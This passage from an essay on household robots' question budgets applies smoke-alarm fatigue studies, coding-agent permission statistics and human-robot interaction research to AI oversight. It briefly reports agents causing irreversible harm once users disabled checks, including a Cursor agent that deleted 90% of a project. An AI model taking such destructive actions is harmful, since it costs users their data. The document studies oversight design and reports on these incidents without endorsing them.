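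*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) compared two villages with ionisation alarms to two with photoelectric alarms. Homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms. *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) randomly assigned the two kinds of alarm to 761 low- and middle-income households in Washington State. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in rural Iowa that tested the alarm nearest the stove, in 628 homes at the final visit.

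| Trial | Time since installation | Ionisation alarms out of action | Photoelectric alarms out of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fazzini and colleagues, Alaska | 6 months | 19% | 4% |
| Mueller and colleagues, Washington | 9 months | 20% | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues, Iowa | 12 months | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, Iowa | 42 months | 20.0% | 13.6% |

The Alaskan figures count only disconnected alarms, while the others include every alarm that didn't work. In both randomised trials, the most common fault was a missing or disconnected battery. People can take batteries for other uses, such as a remote control, but that should happen about equally with both kinds of alarm. Residents in the Washington trial gave nuisance alarms as their main reason for removing or disconnecting the battery (Tormey, 2008, *Not all smoke alarms created equal*).

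The gap in Iowa was much smaller, and so was the difference in nuisance alarms. About 26% of households with ionisation alarms and 13% with photoelectric ones reported a nuisance alarm in the year before the final visit. Alarms reported to have gone off needlessly had about half the odds of still working, compared with the rest. This comparison is weaker than the one between sensors, because sensor type was assigned at random and nuisance alarms were not. It may also understate the effect, because an alarm whose owner took out the battery in the first year couldn't have gone off in the fourth.

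Only about one in five Iowa households reported any nuisance smoke alarms in a year, whereas the example robot asks about five needless questions a day. People may tolerate many more questions than alarms, because a phone message is far less unpleasant than a siren. But turning off the robot's questions may take only a tap, while disabling a smoke alarm usually means climbing on a chair.

### Alarms that were there but didn't sound

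Nuisance alarms were the leading reason people disconnected smoke alarms, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in *Smoke Alarm in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2015). Of the alarms that were present in a fire but failed to operate, 46% had missing or disconnected batteries and another 24% had dead ones. For 2012 to 2016, the share with missing or disconnected batteries was 43%, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. Over the same period, alarms were present but failed in 17% of fatal home fires.

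NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that, in fires large enough to set them off, alarms wired into the mains operated 94% of the time, compared with 81% for battery alarms. Mains alarms are harder to disable, but they also don't depend on anyone replacing a battery, so the gap can't all be due to residents disabling alarms that annoyed them.

Estimates of how many people disable alarms on purpose vary widely. In a survey by the alarm manufacturer First Alert (2024), 41% of people said they had disconnected an alarm after a nuisance alarm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) was based on visits to 1,060 US homes. Of the households with smoke alarms, 8% thought that some weren't working, and 27% of those said they had disabled them deliberately, which is about 2% of households with smoke alarms. Someone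 who disconnects an alarm during dinner and reconnects it afterwards could count in the first survey but not in the second. First Alert also has an interest in a high number, because it sells alarms that it promotes as less prone to nuisance alarms.

Of the 12 households in the CPSC survey that had disconnected an alarm, only four blamed nuisance alarms, while five said that it no longer worked. Twelve households are too few to say much about motives. The survey also tested alarms, and 16% of the households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one with a fault. Such faults are easy to miss because a disabled alarm is as quiet as a working one until there is a fire. Similarly, a robot whose questions somebody has switched off is as quiet as one that has nothing to ask.

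Making an alarm harder to disable may not help. Pharoah, Zweig and colleagues followed 1,200 alarms in a Cape Town settlement for a year (*Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, 2022). The alarms had a tamperproof ten-year battery and a button for silencing false alarms. Nuisance alarms still increased over the year, and many households took the whole device down, though the team doesn't say how many. The team had planned a monthly survey but stopped after two months, partly because many residents resented the repeated interviews.

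One woman there removed her alarm because she saw no use for it, but asked for it back after the alarms had helped save some of the settlement's homes and trust in them had grown. A robot's owner may never get that kind of reminder, because if a question prevents a fire, the neighbours have no fire to talk about.

### Standing permissions in software

Many users of coding agents have switched off some or all of their permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, that 62% of users had either run the agent with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass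 mode.

Many of these permission rules were so broad that they nearly turned the questions off. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming tools, such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, because an agent that may run any Python program can use one to delete files or send them elsewhere. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect turned off the questions about shell commands; in the second, about half had.

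These figures again come from the company itself. Some developers may also bypass the checks on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable. The owner of a household robot doesn't have that option, because the robot works in the only kitchen they have.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, of which 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. In 80 of the 290, a user had let the agent act without approval. Some of those 80 are also among the 31 with uninformative prompts. Among the reports that showed whether users could recover from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss.

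The 80 reports, 28% of the collection, don't prove that automatic approval made accidents more likely. If about a quarter of all sessions ran without checks, roughly a quarter of the reports would involve such sessions even if the checks made no difference. This comparison is loose because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while the bypass figure covers one product in one month. Working out the added risk would also require knowing how many unchecked sessions ended harmlessly, which the reports don't show.

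### Muting, pausing and "always allow"

An owner can cut down the questions without stopping them all. She has several ways to do it:

- She can mute them, so that they arrive without a sound. The robot then waits longer, or carries on if the designer gave it a time limit.
- She can pause them for an hour, much like pressing the silence button on a smoke alarm. They come back without anyone having to remember.
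- She can choose "always allow" for one kind of action.
- She can lower the sensitivity, so that the robot asks only when it estimates a higher risk.

"Always allow" can cover much more than the person intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a single file. The approval prompt offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can also change other files. Suppose a household robot asks to put a tin of tea on the shelf above the oven, and its owner taps "always allow". If the robot records this as permission to use the shelf, it won't ask before putting the swollen battery there too.

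Lowering the sensitivity works well if the robot rates real dangers as riskier than harmless actions. But it may rate an unlisted hazard as only slightly risky, so the question about the battery could be one of the first to disappear.

Repeated interruptions can also lead users to turn off a safeguard completely. Some coding agents run commands in a *sandbox*, which limits the files they can reach. When the sandbox blocks legitimate work, the agent asks to run the command outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that repeated requests lead users to disable the sandbox entirely.

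### When switching off is reasonable

Disabling a warning can be sensible. A household loses nothing by taking down a broken smoke alarm if someone puts up a new one. An owner whose robot only folds towels may reasonably decide that its questions aren't worth reading.

In the example household, reading 1,825 questions at half a minute each takes about 15 hours a year. If the owner catches all 16 dangers, she spends a little under an hour on each. That is worthwhile to prevent a fire, but not to prevent a spilled glass of water. If dangers are ten times rarer, she spends more than nine hours on each. This estimate leaves out the annoyance of being interrupted, which may matter more to her than the lost time.

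She can't reliably tell from her own experience which case she is in. If one safety question in 112 involves danger, there is a 70% chance that none of her first forty will, since (111/112)^40 is about 0.70. After a week, she could conclude from everything she had seen that the robot only asks about harmless things.

Switching off the questions can also be sensible at the time and wrong later. In one of the file-damage reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A robot's owner could make the same mistake by switching off the questions while the robot tidies toys in the living room, then sending it to clear the kitchen a month later with the questions still off.

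Users can keep their old settings even after a product's design changes. When Anthropic made its automatic checker the default in August 2026, it didn't automatically switch users who had already chosen a different default, though some might see a single prompt suggesting the switch.

### Other people in the home

The calculation above counts only the risk to the owner, but other people are often at risk too. In the Cape Town settlement, the alarms gave 11 warnings of real fires or smoke. Neighbours helped in 10 of those cases, and in five the resident wasn't at home. Fire spreads easily between homes there, so a household that took down its alarm also removed a warning that its neighbours could have used.

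The person who receives a robot's questions can switch them off to end the annoyance, but the setting affects everyone in the home. Suppose a woman who lives alone lets her robot put things away without asking, and it keeps the drain cleaner on a low shelf. That may be reasonable for her, but it is dangerous when her three-year-old grandson comes to stay, and the robot no longer asks where to put the drain cleaner. The boy had no say in the setting and is too young to understand it.

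An adult guest is little better off. If the robot works without asking, the guest can't tell whether it had nothing to ask or its questions were switched off.

Much also depends on whether the setting applies to one person or to the whole robot. If the robot sends its questions to a couple and one of them mutes her phone, her partner can still answer, but if she switches the questions off in the robot itself, neither gets any. Her partner may not know she has done this and may leave the robot alone with the battery because he expects it to ask.

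## What studies of robots that ask for help show

Studies of nurses, pilots and programmers are only indirect evidence about the owners of household robots. Some researchers have studied how people respond to robots that ask for help, but most of these robots ask for physical help, such as a push, rather than permission. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a longer study of a robot barista, notes that most research on people and robots covers short interactions because long studies in natural settings take a lot of effort.

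### When people need the robot

Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016), in *Help, Anyone?*, tested whether people would keep helping a robot that repeatedly got stuck. Nineteen pairs built Lego models at separate desks while a wheeled robot carried bricks between them and showed them building instructions. The robot worked properly for the first and last ten minutes. During the twenty minutes in between, every second movement went wrong, and the robot asked for help with sentences such as "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle." An operator in the next room steered it throughout, but the participants believed it was autonomous.

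The robot asked for help 112 times, about six times per pair, and got it every time. One pair did nothing at first despite several attempts, and started helping only after the experimenter came back and told them to follow the robot's instructions.

Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale during the failures, then recovered. Ratings of its contribution to the task fell by about one point on a seven-point scale. None of these changes was statistically significant, which the researchers attribute mostly to the small sample.

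These results are only weak evidence against fatigue. Six requests in twenty minutes is a brief burst, and the participants could see that the robot needed help each time. They were also paid and filled in the questionnaires with an experimenter in the room, which may have made their answers kinder to the robot. The researchers themselves noticed that the frequent requests soon became annoying, especially when the robot got stuck on the last trip of a task.

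The experiment also couldn't have detected reflexive approval, since nobody can push a robot back to its dock without noticing where it is.

In 101 of the 112 cases, the person who had given the robot its last command helped, sometimes together with the other person. Bajones and colleagues suggest that the person who gave the command felt more responsible for the robot. If a household robot tidies up on a schedule, nobody has just given it a command, and each partner in a couple may leave the robot's question for the other.

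### When people are busy with something else

People were much less helpful in a virtual office. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people play an IT administrator who walks from room to room maintaining computers. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The team varied how much time the player had to spare and how often the robot asked for help, from one in five meetings with the player to every meeting.

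The data cover 1,260 requests, an average of nine per person in a 35-minute study. People led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time, and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the remaining cases they helped wrongly or by mistake.

The team described the chance that a person helps with this model:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = h + c₁ + c₂ × b + c₃ × b × r

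Here h is the person's general helpfulness, b is how busy she is, r is the share of recent meetings at which the robot asked, and the c's are constants estimated from the data. The team kept only terms that improved the fit. The model includes r only multiplied by b, so the frequency of requests has no effect in free time, when b is zero. Frequent requests put people off more when they were busier. This resembles the laboratory finding that people neglect an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention.

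On this evidence, an owner watching a film on Sunday evening might still respond after forty questions, but might ignore the same questions on a school morning. However, the pattern comes from half an hour with a cartoon robot, and the measured effect of how often the robot asked rose and fell in ways the model doesn't capture. People also varied widely, with some helping only in their free time and others helping even when they risked being late.

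The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the Lego builders needed the robot to bring their bricks, while the office players got nothing from helping and could lose points for being late. A household robot's owner is more like the builders, because she wants the worktop cleared. She should therefore be less likely to ignore its questions, but she may also be quicker to say yes without reading them.

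A person who refuses a robot's request may be paying more attention than one who agrees to it. RobIn Lab's *All User Study Dialog Transcripts* lists 18 sessions in which participants could be as helpful or as indifferent as they liked. In one, a robot asked a person to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table. The person replied that there were no scissors there. When the robot offered to fetch them, the person told it to do the cutting as well.

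### Office robots that return every day

Robots that stay in a building meet the same people repeatedly, as a household robot would. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots deliver messages and objects but have no arms, so they need people to press lift buttons. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about when they would be willing to help a CoBot. Their stated willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how many times the robot had asked that week, and how recently it had last asked.

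In one part of the survey, participants imagined leaving their office to help the robot and finding someone already at the lift who could have done it. In that case, 47% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody had been there. Even so, 83% said they would help it again at some point. These are predictions about imagined situations, and people may be less patient in real ones. Nanavati and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosenthal in which 37% of office inhabitants noticed a robot seeking help but did not interact with it.

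### What an interruption costs

A question can also disturb what the person is doing. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this with 30 university students in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*. Each student memorised ten words, walked across a room to one of four stations, and wrote the words down there. A robot brought a pen of the right colour, and on 15 of the 16 walks it asked one question about where the student was going.

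The questions had almost no effect on memory. Students recalled 75.3% of the words when the robot asked nothing and between 74.9% and 75.8% when it asked, depending on the kind of question. Of 27 comparisons with the silent walk, only one was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

Students nevertheless rated the robot as less helpful when it asked. The other results depended on how it asked:

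- **Distance:** students found the question significantly more distracting than silence only when the robot was five metres away, the farthest distance tested.
- **Timing:** it made no significant difference whether the robot asked at the start of the walk or in the middle.
- **Content:** the open question "What station are you going to?" was significantly more distracting than silence, but yes-or-no questions about a station were not.

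The distance result may not apply to phone messages, since a quiet loudspeaker is harder to hear from across a room. The result about content suggests a trade-off, because yes-or-no questions seem to disturb people less but are also the easiest to answer yes to without thinking.

The silent walk always came first, so some of the drop in helpfulness could come from boredom or practice. The robot brought the correct pen whatever the student answered, so a wrong answer had no consequences. The team measured students' memory and opinions, but not whether they answered carefully.

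### Does asking make a robot seem less capable?

In *VADER*, Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024) studied a robot's requests for help with 19 volunteers in an office kitchen. All but one of the volunteers completed all the questionnaires. The robot had to clear a table, but two chairs blocked its way. Each volunteer saw one version of the robot that asked for help and one that did not.

The volunteers then rated eight statements. Their ratings of the two versions differed significantly on only one, "I was able to successfully help the robot", which is to be expected because only one version had asked for help. The team concludes that asking did not make the robot seem incompetent.

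That conclusion is stronger than the data support. None of the eight statements that volunteers rated was directly about whether the robot seemed capable. The questionnaire also missed an obvious difference between the robots. Volunteers did not rate the asking robot significantly higher for success, although it always finished the job and the silent one failed. They even tended to agree more that the silent robot had asked for help in good time. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some statements wrongly implied that both versions would ask for help. The asking robot also took more than 15 minutes, compared with about five for the silent one, mostly because it was waiting for its language model to respond.

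Asking lowered people's opinion of the robot in the pen experiment but had no clear penalty in the kitchen. This may be because the pen robot could evidently manage without asking, while the kitchen robot would otherwise have failed. The lift survey fits this explanation, since people were less willing to help again after a needless trip. If people mainly resent questions that turn out to be unnecessary, the example household would probably resent nearly all of its robot's safety questions, because 111 of every 112 concern something harmless.

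### How much control people want at home

Owners may be more patient with questions about things that matter to them. For *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), Yang, Patel and colleagues asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to rank four kinds of household robot for various tasks. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was steered by the user. The participants saw a video and read descriptions but did not use the robots.

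People mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they could teach for watering plants and fetching the mail. They overwhelmingly put the robot they could steer first for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching prescribed medication, and the autonomous one came last. People also wanted more involvement when a robot did a task than when another person did it.

The team also modelled how much in control the participants felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The predicted ratings were 3.4 for the robot the user steers, 2.5 for the one the user teaches and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. People can therefore feel some control over an autonomous robot if they have taught it what to do.

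None of the four robots works alone and stops to ask questions, so the results don't show how many questions people would accept. They do suggest that owners would welcome a say when a task is obviously risky. However, the participants judged whole tasks, and an unlisted hazard can turn up in a task that looks safe. For example, an owner who wants control over medication may be happy to let the robot tidy the kitchen by itself, but the robot could find a swollen battery there.

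### Robots that stayed in people's homes

The experiments and surveys above are all short, and few people in them answered many requests.

| Study | People | Requests answered | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bajones and colleagues | 38, in pairs | About 6 per pair | Help given, ratings |
| Nanavati and colleagues | 140 | 9 per person on average | Help given |
| Rosenthal and Veloso | 50 | None, survey only | Stated willingness to help |
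| Mannem and colleagues | 30 | 15 per person | Memory, ratings |
| Ahn and colleagues | 19 | Help with one blocked route | Ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | 21 | None, survey only | Feeling of control, preferences |

Some robots have stayed in homes for much longer. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes field trials of Hobbit, a robot for older people living alone. Eighteen users in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had one for three weeks, a total of 378 *household-days* (days that one household spends with a robot). The trials examined reliability, acceptance and patterns of use. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) reports a 20-week field study with 20 older people in Germany. That would be 2,800 household-days if everyone had a robot throughout, and far fewer if the robots moved from flat to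 flat.

Companies have run home studies too. In *Developing Autonomous Behaviors for a Consumer Robot to Hang Out near People*, Lee, Atrash and colleagues tested an Amazon robot in homes over a long period, but they studied how well it stayed near household members, not how people answered questions.

None of these studies planted a rare dangerous request among many harmless ones over several weeks. A company with robots in customers' homes may have records of thousands of questions and answers, but those records alone, like Claude Code's approval rate, wouldn't show which approvals were careless.

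### A study that could fill the gap

Researchers who waited for real dangers would see few of them. In the example household, the robot asks about a real danger once every 22 days. At that rate, a trial the size of Hobbit's would yield about 17 such questions, or about two if dangers were ten times rarer. The team would also have to review everything the robot did to find the dangers, and then decide whether to let the robot act when someone carelessly said yes.

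Staging the danger avoids most of these problems. The robot could ask whether to put a harmless dummy of a swollen battery on the shelf above the warm oven. Whatever the owner answered, it would put the dummy somewhere safe. The trial could run for 24 days in each home, with homes assigned at random to one of these groups:

| Group | Questions in 24 days | Staged dangers among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
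| Many questions, one danger | 120 | 1 |
| Few questions, one danger | 12 | 1 |
| Many questions, ten dangers | 120 | 10 |

In the last few days of the study, the researchers would stage a danger and compare how the groups answer the robot's question about it. The first and third groups get the same number of questions, so a difference between them would suggest that people respond to the odds that a question involves danger. Those odds are one in 12 for both the second and third groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the number of questions itself matters. The hospital studies could not separate these two explanations.

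If someone in the third group approved the first nine dangerous actions and got no feedback, she would never learn that her robot often asks about dangers. The team would therefore have to tell her after each one that it was dangerous. This would also give her practice at spotting dangers, so any difference between the groups could partly reflect that practice.

The team should record whether anyone answered, how long the answer took, and whether the person opened the photo before deciding. If an owner had already switched the questions off, that home should count as having missed the danger. Leaving out such homes would make the group that received many questions look more careful than it was. Participants would have to agree to a study of living with a robot without knowing exactly what it was testing, and the team would explain the staged dangers afterwards.

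The number of homes depends on how large an effect the team wants to detect. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after many prompts. To detect a drop of that size between two groups, the number of homes in each, n, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.12²

≈ 103

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Three groups of 103 make 309 homes and 7,416 household-days, about twenty times as many as in the Hobbit trials. Detecting a drop from 17% to 12% would take about 774 homes per group.

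Keeping the robots in fewer homes for longer would save less than it seems, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, three answers from one home would be worth only 1.5 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5)). An owner who caught the first staged danger would probably also watch for the next.

Even this trial may overstate how careful owners are in ordinary life, because real dangers could be much rarer than one question in 120. At a rate of one in 1,200, with five questions a day, researchers would have to keep a robot in each home for eight months to stage a single danger there.

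## Question budgets and the chance of catching a rare unlisted hazard

A *question budget* is a limit on how many questions a robot may ask in a given time. If the budget is too small, the robot takes some dangerous actions without asking, but if it is too large, the owner may stop reading the questions. No study has measured both effects in the same homes, so for now researchers can only model how they interact and see which assumptions matter.

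The idea of rationing people's attention is older than household robots. *Human factors* (2009), a column on computer security, describes a paper co-authored by Angela Sasse, who suggested that companies think of their employees' willingness to follow security rules as a "compliance budget". This willingness runs out, and the same rule uses up more of it in some people than in others.

### Two chances multiplied

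The robot and its owner catch a hazard only if the robot asks about it and the owner then gives the right answer. Let q be the number of questions a day. Write h(q) for the share of hazards the robot asks about, which is its hit rate, and r(q) for the chance that the owner judges correctly when the question concerns a real danger. Then:

share of hazards caught = h(q) × r(q)

A robot that asks more often also asks about less suspicious situations, so h goes up. Meanwhile r probably goes down. The product is highest where its derivative is zero:

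h′(q) × r(q) + h(q) × r′(q) = 0

Dividing by h(q) × r(q) gives:

h′(q) / h(q) = −r′(q) / r(q)

The left side is the proportional gain in h from asking slightly more, and the right side is the proportional loss in r. The gain is larger than the loss until q reaches its best value, and beyond that the loss is larger, so an extra question does more harm than good.

The example household meets one hazard about every 20 days, or 18 a year. The values of h and r in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

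| Questions a day | h | r | Hazards caught | Hazards caught if r stays at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| 30 | 99% | 20% | about 20% | 59% |

If r falls as in the third column, five questions a day is the best of the three settings. At 30 a day, about 15 hazards a year go ahead, almost all because the owner approves them when asked. The robot fails to ask about only one hazard every five or six years, so it would look excellent in an engineer's test.

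If r stays at 60% however often the robot asks, asking more always raises the chance of catching the hazard. When people disagree about how often a robot should ask, their only disagreement may therefore be over how fast r falls as the robot asks more.

The smooth curves h = q / (q + 0.5) and r = 0.8 × e^(−0.05q) approximate the values in the table and let us roughly estimate the best setting between its rows. With these curves, the condition above becomes 0.5 / (q × (q + 0.5)) = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 2.9. At about three questions a day, the household catches 59% of its hazards.

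Any budget between 1.5 and 6 questions a day still catches about 55% or more. If r falls twice as fast, the best budget is two questions a day, and if it falls half as fast, it is about four. So with these curves, a designer who knows r only roughly could still choose a decent budget, although 30 questions a day would be far too many.

### How much attention is an extra question worth?

Going from half a question a day to five raises h from 50% to 90%, a proportional gain of 80%, so r could fall from 80% to about 44% before the household was worse off. Going from five to 30 raises h from 90% to 99%, a proportional gain of only 10%, so the extra questions do harm if r falls from 60% to below 54.5%. Once a robot already asks about most hazards, asking more often helps only if the owner's care barely declines.

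The evidence on r is mixed. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, and the drop was far too large for the extra questions to offset. The air traffic controllers at centres with many false alerts, however, responded as well as those at centres with few.

Explanations may account for some of the difference. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Giving people information afterwards can also make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms. But she reports that when a hazard produces many false alarms, warnings become less effective over time at prompting early action.

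Questions about preferences, such as which mug to use, also affect r. They add to q but not to h, because they catch no hazards. With the smooth curves above, adding three preference questions a day to the three safety questions would cut the share of hazards caught from 59% to 51%.

The formula also leaves out owners who switch the questions off. If d(q) is the share of homes where they are off, it becomes:

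share of hazards caught = (1 − d(q)) × h(q) × r(q)

In the Washington smoke alarm trial, 5% of the photoelectric alarms and 20% of the more nuisance-prone ionisation alarms were not working after nine months. Suppose 5% of owners switch off a robot that asks five questions a day, 20% switch off one that asks 30, and r stays at 60% for the owners who leave it on. The robot then catches 51% of hazards at five questions a day and 48% at 30. So asking more often can catch fewer hazards because more owners switch the robot off, even if nobody reads the questions less carefully.

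This probably overstates the loss, because it treats the owners who switch the questions off as no less careful than the rest.

### The case for asking often

A question takes a few seconds, so it can be worth asking about an unlikely hazard that could kill someone. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes this argument by retelling Aesop's fable. The boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, no wolf comes, and the villagers call him an alarmist. He protests that he never said there was a wolf. He thought the chance was low but worth mentioning, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf.

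Weather forecasters have a formal version of this, the *cost–loss rule*, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies to the same fable. If responding costs C and an unprevented attack costs L, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds C/L. The paper puts the response at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance exceeds 10%, even though up to nine in ten warnings would be false.

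For a household robot the rule is far more demanding. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the owner's time, which she values at $20 an hour, and a kitchen fire costs $50,000. The question costs about 17 cents, so the robot should ask whenever the chance of a fire exceeds one in 300,000. It could hardly rule out a risk that small for anything it does near an oven. If it asked about all 100 of its daily decisions, the owner would spend 50 minutes a day answering.

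In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) got the same result with a program that screens AI agents' actions and refers some to a person. He counted letting through a catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as making a needless referral. The best policy under that weighting was to refer almost everything, assuming that the person caught every danger. He points out that a less extreme ratio would have led to fewer referrals.

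An unnecessary question does far less harm than a missed hazard, but it takes up more than the seconds needed to answer it. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) argues that every unnecessary interruption leaves less attention for everything else that needs it, and discusses a tax on interruptions. On this view, asking the owner about a lemon slightly raises the chance that they will misjudge the question about the battery.

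When the stakes are high, the robot should catch as many hazards as possible, which may require asking fewer questions. If r falls as in the first table, the robot that asks 30 times a day prevents fewer fires than the one that asks five times, even if the owner's time is worth nothing.

Roulston and Smith worked out what happens to the cost–loss rule when people stop heeding frequent warnings. In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of warnings that people act on equals the warning threshold t. If the forecaster warns at 50%, people heed half of the warnings. A forecaster with threshold t warns before a share 1 − t² of the events, so people act before a share t × (1 − t²) of them, which is h × r again. If acting costs almost nothing, the best threshold is the one that maximises this share:

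1 − 3t² = 0, so t = 1/√3 ≈ 58%

With the threshold at 10%, the forecaster warns before 99% of events, but people act before only about 10% of them. Raising the threshold to 58% lowers the share of events with a warning to 67% but raises the share people act on to 38%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high under the ordinary rule.

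The more realistic version, in which high probabilities are rarer than low ones and people's intolerance of false alarms can vary, supports restraint less strongly. When C/L is 0.01, moving to the best threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half if confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant. If confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, it reduces it by less than 5%, because those people act only on near-certain warnings, which they hardly ever get.

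A robot facing an unlisted hazard may be close to that second situation. It will seldom be confident that the foil packet is dangerous, so a smaller budget won't much help an owner who responds only to confident questions. Roulston and Smith call the link between threshold and compliance "poorly understood". They add that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold changes over time.

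### Simulated reviewers who get tired

Turan also simulated a person whose reliability falls as referrals pile up. In his model, the person catches every danger in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

He hand-labelled 125 actions, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder, and classed 83 as dangerous. A language model and a set of fixed rules scored each action for risk. The program referred every action that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, and he varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through.

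| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that pass at the best setting | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25 and everything referred, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor at the 65th action and stays there for the remaining 60. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, that alone would let about 52% of them pass. So the result follows almost entirely from the assumed curve, as Turan says. He didn't fit the curve to real people, and he presents the simulation as a reason to run a human study.

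The model leaves out rest, but its results for a household depend heavily on it. Suppose the owner has a capacity of 25 and recovers fully every night. At five questions a day she never tires, and at 30 a day her reliability falls only to 90% by the last question. With the h values from the first table, 30 questions a day would beat five. If she never recovers, she reaches the 20% floor after 13 days at five questions a day, or in just over two days at 30. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for quick questions spread over months.

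Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). *Learning to defer* means training a program to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Most such programs are designed as if the person were equally accurate all day. The paper's system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already passed on.

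In their simulation the person first warms up and then tires. If ρ is the number of cases so far, accuracy w follows these two formulas:

w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)², up to the peak

w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid))), after the peak

Here ρ_peak is the workload at which accuracy peaks, ρ_mid is the workload halfway through the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. On one collection of images, the simulated people started at 70–90% accuracy and peaked at 80–100% after 5 to 20 images. Their accuracy was halfway through its decline after 50 to 100 images and levelled off at 40–50%.

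FALCON learns by trial and error when to pass an image to a person, based on the image and the person's workload so far. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the share of images it may pass on, for example 55% and 65%. Training applies a growing penalty whenever the share falls outside these limits. FALCON learns to pass on the images that are hard for it, but to handle some of these itself once the person is tired.

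On all four image collections, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume a person's performance stays constant, however the designer divided the work. This result is less impressive because the simulated people in the tests tired according to the same kind of curve as those in training. Fatigue also reset to zero between sessions, which the team describes as an approximation of a night's sleep.

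The curve depends only on how much work the person has done, so a hundred difficult images tire the simulated person as much as a hundred trivial ones. A household robot's owner has few questions to answer, but the right answer is nearly always yes, and neither FALCON nor Turan's model includes that.

### What can a robot on a budget rank by?

A robot that may ask only three questions a day has to compare situations, because asking about a lemon could leave it unable to ask about a battery later. It also has to choose before seeing what else will come up that day. If it asks its last question at ten in the morning, it must either leave doubtful objects alone until midnight or handle them without asking.

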